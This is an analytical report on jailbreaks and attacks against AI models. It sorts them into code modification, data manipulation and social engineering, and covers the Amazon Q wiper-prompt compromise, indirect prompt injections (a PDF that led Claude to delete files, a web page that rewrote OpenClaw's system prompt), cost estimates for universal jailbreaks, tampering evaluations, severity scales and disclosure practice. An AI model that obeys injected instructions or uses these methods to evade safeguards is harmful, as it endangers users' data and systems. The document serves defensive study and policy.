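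The disagreement comes mainly from how the attackers worked. FAR.AI wrote all 1,500 combinations in advance and did not adapt them to the models' replies. An expert at the institute can see which part of a prompt triggered a refusal, change that part and try again.

Suppose an attack requires six separate choices with ten options each, and only one combination works. A random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the model's replies show when an individual choice is right, the attacker can settle the choices one at a time in at most 60 tries. Real replies give less clear feedback, but even a little can greatly shorten the search. Timm and colleagues left such adaptive methods out of the first edition because running them against every model and request would have cost too much.

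The tasks and techniques also differed. FAR.AI sent ordinary chat messages, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, while the institute's work included agents that used tools over many steps. A long task gives an attacker more opportunities to hide the purpose of a request. The techniques in FAR.AI's collection were largely public, so developers had been able to train against them, whereas the institute's experts could invent new ones.

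Timing may account for some of the difference for GPT-5.6. The institute attacked pre-launch versions, while FAR.AI tested the released product. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 processor hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The released model may have resisted attacks that had worked a few weeks earlier. But the institute had succeeded in every round, so fixing the known attacks is weak evidence that a new group of experts would fail.

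A fixed test is therefore much more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. Whatever the test's limits, anyone with $58 and the right software could expect to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, FAR.AI estimates that finding one in a given domain would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. That minimum applies to an attacker who draws combinations at random from FAR.AI's collection, not to an expert who reads the replies and adapts.

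Timm and colleagues also caution that passing their standard does not make a model secure, although a model that fails it lacks defences that other companies already use. The clean results show that copying and combining known techniques still works on some leading models but no longer achieves much against others. An attacker who wants a universal jailbreak for the more resistant models needs skill, an adaptive search program or help from someone who has already found one.

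## Attacks that fit more than one category

Some attacks resemble one category but may belong to another. A customer who uploads examples to a fine-tuning service, for instance, supplies data to change a model's weights. Similarly, a web page can contain the same persuasive wording that another attacker would type into a chat.

### Six border cases

Fine-tuning through a vendor's interface is data manipulation, because the customer writes only the training file and the vendor runs the training that changes the weights. NIST takes the opposite view, which is reasonable because changing the weights is the whole purpose. The category depends on who runs the training, because a vendor can reject the file or test the finished model before handing it over. Nobody can do either when a person trains a downloaded copy at home, so that person is modifying code, even if the file is identical.

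A prompt filled with invented exchanges is social engineering, even though it looks like a training file, because the weights stay the same and the examples lose their effect when the conversation ends. A developer would find nothing to remove from the training data. The category depends on where the attacker puts the examples, so the same exchanges would be data manipulation in a document that a stranger's assistant retrieves.

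An attacker who computes a string on an open model and types it into a closed one is also using social engineering, because the attacker reads the open model's weights but changes neither model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) puts such attacks in a group of their own, "white-box transferable", a name that describes how they are prepared. It tests attacks on open models and on closed ones, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The closed model's developer can't take away access to the open model's weights, because another company published them, so it can only try to stop the string when it arrives.

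The pre-filled reply is the hardest to classify. It consists only of words, lasts for one reply and affects only the caller, but it counts as code modification because the caller writes in the model's turn. Similarly, a caller who enters invented exchanges through the API as the model's own earlier replies is modifying code, while a user who pastes them into one chat message is not. The distinction matters because the two versions need different defenses. The company that runs the interface can block text in the model's turn, but it can't stop users from asking the model to begin its reply with certain words.

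Persuasive text on a web page that a model reads is data manipulation. MITRE ATLAS records a similar test with a PDF, in which researchers hid a message claiming that the computer was a safe place to try dangerous commands. Claude, which was operating the computer for a user, acted on this claim and ran a disguised command that deleted the user's files. ATLAS labels the attack both an indirect prompt injection and a jailbreak. Although the message worked by persuasion, social engineering covers only input that the attacker gives the model directly. This attack is data manipulation because the user, who was the victim, gave the model the PDF.

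Suppose a caller poses as the model's developer and persuades an employee of the rail company to add a line to the system prompt. This classification counts the attack as code modification, although a security manager would call it social engineering. The attack meets the rule that an attacker must change a part directly, even though the employee does the typing, because the employee is not part of the deployed system and the system prompt is the first part of it to change. Requiring a second person to approve each change might help the rail company. Training the model to resist persuasion would not, because nobody tried to persuade the model.

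ATLAS also describes a test in which a researcher deceived people to reach their agents. The researcher published a "skill", a package of instructions that users install for an agent, and used a script to inflate its download count. When the agent asked for permission to run a command, users approved it because the web address in it looked like the real skill library's. The command did no harm. Because the installed skill was a lasting addition to the agent, the attack was also code modification.

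### The Amazon Q compromise

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Programmers had installed it more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, develops the Amazon Q Developer extension publicly on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change through a "pull request". AWS also sells CodeBuild, a service that automatically builds and tests software, and a project can set it to run code proposed by strangers. AWS (2025) found that an outsider had exploited this setup to copy an access token, which works like a password, from the build system's memory. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds that the token had inappropriate permissions, which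 let the outsider put code directly into the project.

The hacker told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* looked for the late-June pull request the hacker had described, but found no activity in the project that month from the account that later added the malicious code. The hacker may have used another account, so it remains unclear whether the pull request existed.

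Zenity Labs reconstructed the rest from public GitHub records. On the evening of Sunday 13 July 2025 (UTC), the hacker put a malicious prompt into a backup file that a different account had added less than an hour earlier. Twenty minutes later, the hacker changed the script that packages the extension so that it fetched this file and replaced part of the extension's code with it. The script did this only when building a version for release, which kept the change out of ordinary tests. The security researcher Michael Bargury, quoted by The Stack, pointed out that splitting the attack in two meant the prompt never had to appear in the project's main branch, where other programmers might have read it.

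AWS released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July. It had passed Amazon's verification, according to Fortune (2025). JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code was meant to start Q's command-line tool with the malicious prompt, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Zenity Labs found that the code also started the tool with every action approved in advance, so the tool would not have asked for confirmation.

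The attack failed because of a mistake in the hacker's code. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from executing, while Wiz's *CodeBreach* says it executed on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Both could be true if the computers started the command and then rejected it. ATLAS describes the incident as though the agent had deleted files, but McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reports AWS's statement that no customers lost data. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* also judged the actual risk to be low. The hacker claimed they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and could have done far more damage.

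According to Zenity Labs' timeline, AWS removed the malicious code from the packaging script the day after it released version 1.84.0, and published version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after that release. AWS issued its security bulletin nearly five days after publishing 1.85.0, and 11 hours after 404 Media first reported the incident.

The compromise was code modification: the hacker changed the extension's source code, which would have affected everyone who installed that version until they updated. It was also an attempted jailbreak in the broad sense, because the added code switched off the confirmations that protect users from destructive commands. Since the attack failed due to a coding mistake, it does not show whether the model would have followed the prompt. A model trained to distrust instructions in files and web pages might have had little reason to refuse, because the prompt would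 have looked as if the user had written it.

AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a new version, but Wiz later found a related weakness in other AWS projects. AWS (2026) then audited all its open-source repositories and reported that nobody else had exploited it.

Attackers could also target the same assistant through files it read. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (AWS, October 2025) acknowledged that a malicious file could inject instructions if a user had a chat open and deliberately accessed the file. This is data manipulation, and replacing a GitHub token would not prevent it.

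A flaw from June 2026 is harder to classify. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), software behind the Q extensions could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files once a user had opened the project and chosen to trust it. The files arrive as data, but the software runs their commands without the model interpreting them. This is an ordinary software flaw unless the commands change the assistant's own instructions or settings, in which case the attack is code modification.

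### One label or several

A company that follows Xu and colleagues in classifying each attack only by its dominant mechanism can send each incident to one team and count it once. The public vulnerability record for the Q compromise, reproduced in RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* (2025), rates the severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10, and similarly gives only one weakness code, CWE-506 (embedded malicious code). With that code, the problem can go to the people who can fix it. But a team searching vulnerability records by weakness code for attacks on AI agents would miss the case, because CWE-506 doesn't show that the malicious program was meant to give an agent a prompt.

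Choosing the dominant mechanism also takes judgement, and the choice can change the results. GPTFuzzer, for example, is an attack program that uses a language model to vary complete jailbreak prompts. Xu and colleagues classify it as template-based, while Hong and colleagues place it among attacks that a language model generates, and both descriptions are accurate. In Hong and colleagues' experiments on open-weight models, searches assisted by a language model seemed to have an advantage over attacks that only rewrite the request, but the advantage reversed when they left out GPTFuzzer. Someone who classified GPTFuzzer differently could have reached the opposite conclusion about which kind of attack was stronger. All of these attacks are social engineering by point of intervention, so the disagreement doesn't directly affect the three categories.

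A test of the agent OpenClaw, recorded in ATLAS, supports Hong and colleagues' use of several labels. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page that researchers had prepared. Hidden instructions on the page made the agent download and run a script, which added text to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt. From then on, a greeting from the user made the agent fetch tasks from the researchers' server and carry them out.

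The researchers manipulated data and modified code, and a defender has to repair both. If the defender labels the attack only as data manipulation and takes down the page, the victim's agent will keep following the researchers' instructions. Restoring the file, as a defender would who labels the attack only as code modification, leaves the page up, and it can take over the next visitor's agent.

Giving an attack several labels also has drawbacks. ATLAS assigns seven techniques to the Q compromise, from obtaining the token to destroying data. The list describes the attack well, but a manager with time for one repair can't tell from it that the token problem should be fixed first. The last label refers to a deletion that AWS says never happened, so a count of incidents by label would include it anyway. Loose labelling would also make "social engineering" nearly meaningless, because almost any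 attack that uses a prompt depends partly on the prompt's wording.

Some of the disagreement comes from using one label to describe several things. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) criticises earlier schemes for classifying attacks by their form or by how someone generated them. It instead classifies harmful prompts by the type of cyberattack they serve, such as phishing, which several models decide by vote. Mao and colleagues classify each attack twice, by its impact and by the permissions the attacker needs. A classification can record an attack's purpose, technique and impact separately, in addition to what the attacker changed.

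The three categories therefore work best when each step of an attack gets one label and the whole attack can have several. A step is one change to one part of the system. The PDF containing arguments meant to persuade Claude gets one label, data manipulation, with persuasion noted separately as its technique. The OpenClaw attack gets two labels in order, data manipulation and then code modification. The Q compromise gets only one label despite its seven ATLAS techniques, because every change the hacker made was to the code, settings or instructions around the model.

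This approach requires defenders to know what happened and in what order, which they often don't. Zenity Labs, for instance, could not establish how the hacker's second change reached the project's main branch. A company that needs totals can count each attack by its first known step, as long as it keeps the full sequence for whoever makes the repairs. In the OpenClaw case, someone who knew only the first step would find the web page but leave the altered system prompt in place.

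## Comparing access, cost, persistence and severity

Knowing which part of a system an attacker changed helps predict what the attack costs, how long it lasts and who can repair the damage. The table compares the three categories on these points.

| | Code modification | Data manipulation | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The weights of an open model, or a way into the developer's or operator's systems | A place to put text that a developer will collect or a model will read | An ordinary account |
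| Skill and cost | Less than $5 to remove refusals from an open model with 70 billion weights; a theft, break-in or inside job for a hosted one | Almost nothing for an email or web page; less than $0.20 for a small fine-tuning file in 2023; unknown for a leading model's pretraining data | From nothing, for a known trick on a weak model, to months of expert work |
| How long it lasts | Until someone restores the original; indefinitely in copies | Until someone deletes the text and any notes made from it, or retrains the model | One conversation, although the attacker can reuse the technique |
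| Who is affected | Everyone who uses the altered version | Everyone whose assistant reads the text or runs on the poisoned model | The attacker's own conversation, and anyone the attacker harms with the result |
| Whether the provider can see it | In change records on its own servers; not on a private copy | The text is visible, but among a great many harmless ones | Yes, every message passes through its servers |
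| Main defence | Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights; change control and signed files | Checking sources, limiting tools, confirming actions | Safety training, classifiers, account limits |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Yes on a server; no once copies circulate | Easily for a web page; with difficulty for a backdoor nobody has found | The system needs no repair, but the attacker keeps the answer |

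Each category includes both easy and difficult attacks. Code modification is the cheapest way to stop a model refusing if its weights are public, and probably the most expensive if they are on a developer's servers. Poisoned documents are cheap to write, and 250 of them made small models produce nonsense, but nobody has shown that so few could give a leading model a jailbreak backdoor. The cost of social engineering depends mostly on the target model. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost $58 on one leading model. The search found none on two others, where FAR.AI put the cost at more than $14,200.

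### Two companies and three attackers

Suppose a ferry company offers the same kind of assistant as the rail company, but runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Both assistants can issue free-travel codes to staff who give a staff number. Both companies face a customer who lies in the chat, a contractor who uses a login to the rulebook to add a false exemption, and an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password.

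If the two models follow their system prompts equally well, the customer has about the same chance of getting a travel code from either assistant. The rail company's developer runs classifiers, but it built them to catch subjects such as malware and weapons, and a request for a travel code looks harmless. If the customer asks for malware instead, those classifiers may block the reply, while the ferry company may have only its model's own refusals.

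The contractor can do the same damage at both companies. Neither model can detect that the rulebook is wrong, and the rail company's developer can't correct a page it doesn't control. Each company has to find the edit, restore the earlier page and cancel the codes. Software that checks staff numbers before issuing a code would stop both the contractor and the customer, whichever model the company uses.

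The intruder can do much more at the ferry company than at the rail company. At the rail company, the stolen password gives access to the company's account with the developer, where the intruder can rewrite the system prompt and change some settings but can't alter the weights or the developer's classifiers. The developer also keeps its own records. At the ferry company, the password gives access to the server, so the intruder can replace the weights, edit the conversation template, delete any filter and perhaps erase the logs. The rail company can recover by restoring its prompt and changing the password, but the ferry company has to reinstall everything from files it can verify.

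The number of conversations exposed to the false exemption is the conversations per day, times the share in which the assistant reads the changed part, times the days until someone repairs it. Suppose each assistant has 1,000 conversations a day and reads the staff travel page in 4% of them. The customer's lie reaches one conversation. The contractor's edit reaches 1,000 × 0.04 × 5, or 200, if the company notices after five days. An altered system prompt reaches all 2,000 conversations in two days. Even if the lie worked every time and the edit only one time in ten, the edit could affect 20 times as many conversations, a difference that a success rate per attempt doesn't measure.

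### Why success rates from different papers cannot be ranked

The evidence for the three categories is in units that can't be converted into one another, so it can't be used to rank the attacks on a single scale. FAR.AI's figures are in dollars per universal jailbreak, and the poisoning result is a number of documents. Gray Swan's rates, which range from 2.3% to 94.3% according to iAfrica, are the chance of at least one success within 15 prompt-injection attacks.

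Rates within a single category can be just as hard to compare. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks on 11 models, six hosted and five open-weight, with nine defences and with none. Because some attacks and defences need access to the weights, only 1,662 combinations were possible, including those with no attack. They tested each combination on the same 100 harmful requests, and three automated judges graded the replies. Every attack was a single message, so the results concern only social engineering.

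Across 16 attacks with no added defence, GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies 4.7% of the time on average, but 41.8% of the time under the most effective attack. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 11.0% and 68.0%. The higher figure is a better measure of the risk, because an attacker who can try all 16 will keep using whichever works best.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model failed to understand the attack. Ministral-8B, a small open model, answered 55.2% of the harmful requests when the researchers asked plainly, but only 24.8% on average when an attack disguised them. It could not always understand requests written in code or reversed text. Across the open models, attacks turned a harmful answer into a harmless one in 20.3% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the hosted models. Attacks produced new harmful answers at nearly the same rate in both groups, 21.2% for the open models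 and 20.4% for the hosted ones.

An attack's success can also depend on which models the attacker uses to prepare it. In ABJAttack, a helper model turns the harmful request into a role description for the target. The attack succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 61% of requests when the helper was Vicuna-13B, an older model with little refusal training, and on 27% when Qwen3-8B was its own helper. GPT-5.2 was a worse helper than Vicuna, partly because it refused to write the description for 14% of the requests.

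The choice of judge made an even larger difference. Hong and colleagues regraded the saved replies from this experiment. One judge, from the HarmBench benchmark, checks whether a reply carries out a given behaviour. They ran it twice, first with the attacker's disguised prompt as the description of the behaviour, then with the original harmful request. They gave another judge only the reply. The table shows the percentage of replies each judge classified as harmful.

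| Helper model | HarmBench judge, given the disguised prompt | HarmBench judge, given the original request | Judge that saw only the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8 | 6.2 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0 | 18.0 | 61.0 |

Two papers could therefore report success rates of 94% and 10% for identical replies, and a reader comparing them would conclude that one attack was more than nine times as effective. Hong and colleagues used the third judge for their main results, but they had no human labels to show which judge was most accurate.

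Hong and colleagues also measured how each defence affected answers to harmless requests. A simple output filter cut harmful replies on the hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also cut their accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points, from 89.2%. The filter worked from a list of forbidden phrases, so its result is weak evidence about the trained classifiers that developers use. On the open models, a method that estimates a request's intent before answering cut harmful replies from 37.9% to 6.9% and accuracy by only 4 points, though scores on a test of following written instructions fell by 11.7 points. Adding an optimised safety instruction to the prompt made harmful replies slightly more common according to the main judge and had no clear effect according to HarmBench's.

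Newer models have replaced several of those in the test, so the individual rates are already dated, though the warning about method is likely to last longer. Rates can be compared when the requests, number of attempts, helper, settings and judge are the same. Developers seldom publish rates that can be compared in this way. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, they have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not whether the model is secure or how it compares with a competitor's.

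### Tampering as a test for prompting

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, avoided much of this problem by attacking the same models in two ways. They trained Llama 3 8B with eight unlearning methods, which are intended to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, in this case hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by another team, for 65 in total.

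They then tried five input attacks, which change only the prompt, and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks disturbed the model's activations, and the others changed its weights, by deleting the less important ones or by fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the original model and the best version from four of the methods answered correctly. Guessing scores 25%.

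| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Against representation rerouting, the best prompt gained two points and tampering gained 40, so someone who tested it only with prompts would wrongly think it had nearly erased the knowledge. Fine-tuning never needed more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted best, but it damaged the model's writing so badly that the model's score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

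For a hosted model, the gap between the last two columns roughly measures how much protection the developer gains by keeping the weights private. The gap was 38 points for representation rerouting. The developer loses that protection if someone steals the weights or finds a better prompt.

Che and colleagues also checked whether developers could use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has found yet. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute contributed another attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore fine-tune its own model before release to get a cautious estimate of what prompting might extract, though the five exceptions show that this estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit.

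Gentler tampering was a weaker attack but a better indicator of which models were vulnerable. Models whose safeguards weakened after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, or after some weights were deleted, also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. The researchers used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the most successful input attack would work on each model. When the four included tampering attacks, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and the share of variation explained (the correlation squared) rose from about 59% to 69%.

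The 65 models are a narrow sample, because all of them came from Llama 3 8B and most were successive versions from the same training runs. A separate jailbreaking experiment used nine models, eight of them trained to refuse. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompting, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two. Tampering results did correlate well with those of a multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs. We don't know whether any of this holds for the largest models, and only their developers are well placed to find out.

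### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack does. Disagreement over that question took a leading model out of use in June 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the United States government shut off access to it because of an alleged jailbreak. The alleged jailbreak was the code-repair request that Amazon had reported. Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, and it was available worldwide by 4 July, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

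The government evidently considered the bypass dangerous enough to justify the disruption, but Anthropic considered it minor because less capable models could find the same flaws. The rules Anthropic published afterwards follow this reasoning. The company regards finding flaws as useful on balance, because defenders can then fix them, but it tries to stop Fable 5 from writing programs that exploit them automatically.

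Both sides could be right about the flaws Amazon found and still disagree about the technique. A responsible tester may demonstrate a bypass on an easy target and stop there. If the same wording would also have got Fable 5 to find flaws that normally take a top expert to find, the government had good reason for alarm, however ordinary the reported examples were. If it worked only on requests close to the repair work that Anthropic wants to allow, the suspension was an overreaction. The published accounts don't show which is true, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who generally think developers play down jailbreaks, call this one "narrow".

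### Anthropic's draft scale and the Log4Shell example

Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to give companies and governments common terms for discussing jailbreaks. Its collaborators included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A rater scores a jailbreak on four measures. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other public models. Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

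The total determines a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points works like multiplying risks. If each point stood for a threefold increase, one extra point for capability gain and another for breadth would mean nine times the risk.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects it, so the rater stops there and assigns CJS-0.

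This makes sense from an attacker's point of view, since nobody needs a jailbreak to do what a free scanner does. Oddly, it also means that one company's weak safeguards could lower the official severity of jailbreaks at every other company. As FAR.AI points out in its leaderboard announcement, an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If a poorly protected model gives equivalent help, jailbreaking a well-protected one gives the attacker nothing extra and scores zero.

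The rule of stopping at zero also affects the Amazon case. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws, the bypass scores CJS-0 before a rater considers what else the technique might do. Outsiders have reason to examine the rule closely because Anthropic wrote it within weeks of losing access to its own market.

Raters may raise a calculated level that is too low, but they may never lower one. For example, they may raise it if no fix will be available soon, or if the output is especially dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. A technique that found Log4Shell in 2021 and nothing else would have scored zero for breadth, but a rater could still have raised its level.

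### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports that the forum invited comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the standard severity rating for software flaws, and describes what the lowest and highest scores mean.

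| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

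Capability gain and scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the other two scores measure how likely someone is to use it. The final rating, from low to critical, combines all four, but capability gain limits how far the other three can raise or lower it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic. Such attacks are already for sale, so getting a model to launch one gains the attacker nothing unless the model does it better.

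The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, and that a company should handle it through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings. The baseline also moves as models improve, so a jailbreak that deserves a 2 in 2026 might deserve a zero in 2028. Anyone comparing ratings therefore needs to know their dates.

Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write the framework. The Forum advised against relying on version 1.0 while it was still collecting comments.

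### Rating the other two categories

Both scales measure how much hacking ability an attacker gains from a jailbroken model. They suit attacks in which a person types a prompt and gets an answer, but work poorly for attacks that turn a model against someone else.

The Amazon Q compromise would probably have scored zero for capability gain, because the hacker already knew how to write a command that deletes files and wanted other people's assistants to run it. The attack could have reached everyone who installed the extension, but neither scale scores the number of victims. EchoLeak, the email that could make Microsoft's assistant leak private data, would probably also score zero, because the attacker would have gained access to information but no new skill. For attacks that score zero, the Forum advises using ordinary security ratings, which the Q compromise received.

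A backdoor from poisoned training data is an even worse fit. Only the attacker knows the trigger, so the backdoor would score low for ease of discovery, which would lower its total. But this secrecy also keeps the developer from finding the backdoor and could let the attacker use it for years.

Removing the refusals of an open-weight model fits better in some respects. The altered model has no safeguards left, it will help with many kinds of attack, a novice can use it, and the method is public. These properties suggest high scores, but capability gain depends on what was already available. The first altered copy of an unusually capable model might rate as critical, while the hundredth adds no capability. A rating would therefore be more useful before the developer releases the weights, when it can still influence the decision to release them.

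According to Kumari, Microsoft instead proposes judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, rather than by the technique. This test works for all three categories. It is less useful for deciding which flaw to fix first, because the consequences may not be known until someone exploits the flaw. They also depend on the system, since the same technique can be trivial in a chatbot and disastrous in an agent that makes payments.

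A scale for all three categories could keep the existing scores and add one for exposure. If each point of exposure means ten times as many conversations, the customer's lie in the example scores 0, the contractor's edit 2.3 and the altered system prompt 3.3. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh exposure against capability gain, because a jailbreak that helps one person attack a power station may matter far more than an altered prompt that gives 2,000 people a wrong fare.

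Neither scale covers biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on scales for those areas too.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A severity scale is of little use if the person who finds a jailbreak has no way to report it. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They identify three faults in current practice: many companies have no official way to report a jailbreak, the programmes that exist usually require broad non-disclosure agreements, and developers grade the reports themselves by unpublished standards.

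In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and that researchers cannot describe a method through a button for rating one answer.

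OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must be accepted and cannot publish their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the flaw. It is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, since biological weapons are hardly a smaller risk.

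They ask developers to make four changes now:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers
- publish the standard for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm
- share jailbreak data and fixes with competitors regularly

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, notify every affected developer and government body at once, and let the finder publish after a limited period. Developers would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks it received and how long fixes took. They base the idea on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI,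 a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

The comparison with software is weaker in one respect. Delaying publication by a few months often gives a software company time to correct the faulty code. A model developer may block a particular jailbreak but leave the underlying weakness in place, as the UK institute's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest. Publishing even a general description could then help attackers find a variant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's limits on what researchers publish reduce this risk but can't remove it.

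A clearinghouse would also help more with some categories than others. It suits a typed jailbreak that works on several hosted models, because a few developers can each change their own systems. Fixing a tampered conversation template or a planted instruction may require action from a file-sharing site, a software maker or a web page's owner, so its notification list would have to extend well beyond AI developers. If someone finds a better way to remove refusals from an open-weight model, the developer can improve its next release but can't repair the copies people already have. A waiting period would delay attackers who don't yet know the method, but it wouldn't give anyone time to fix those copies.
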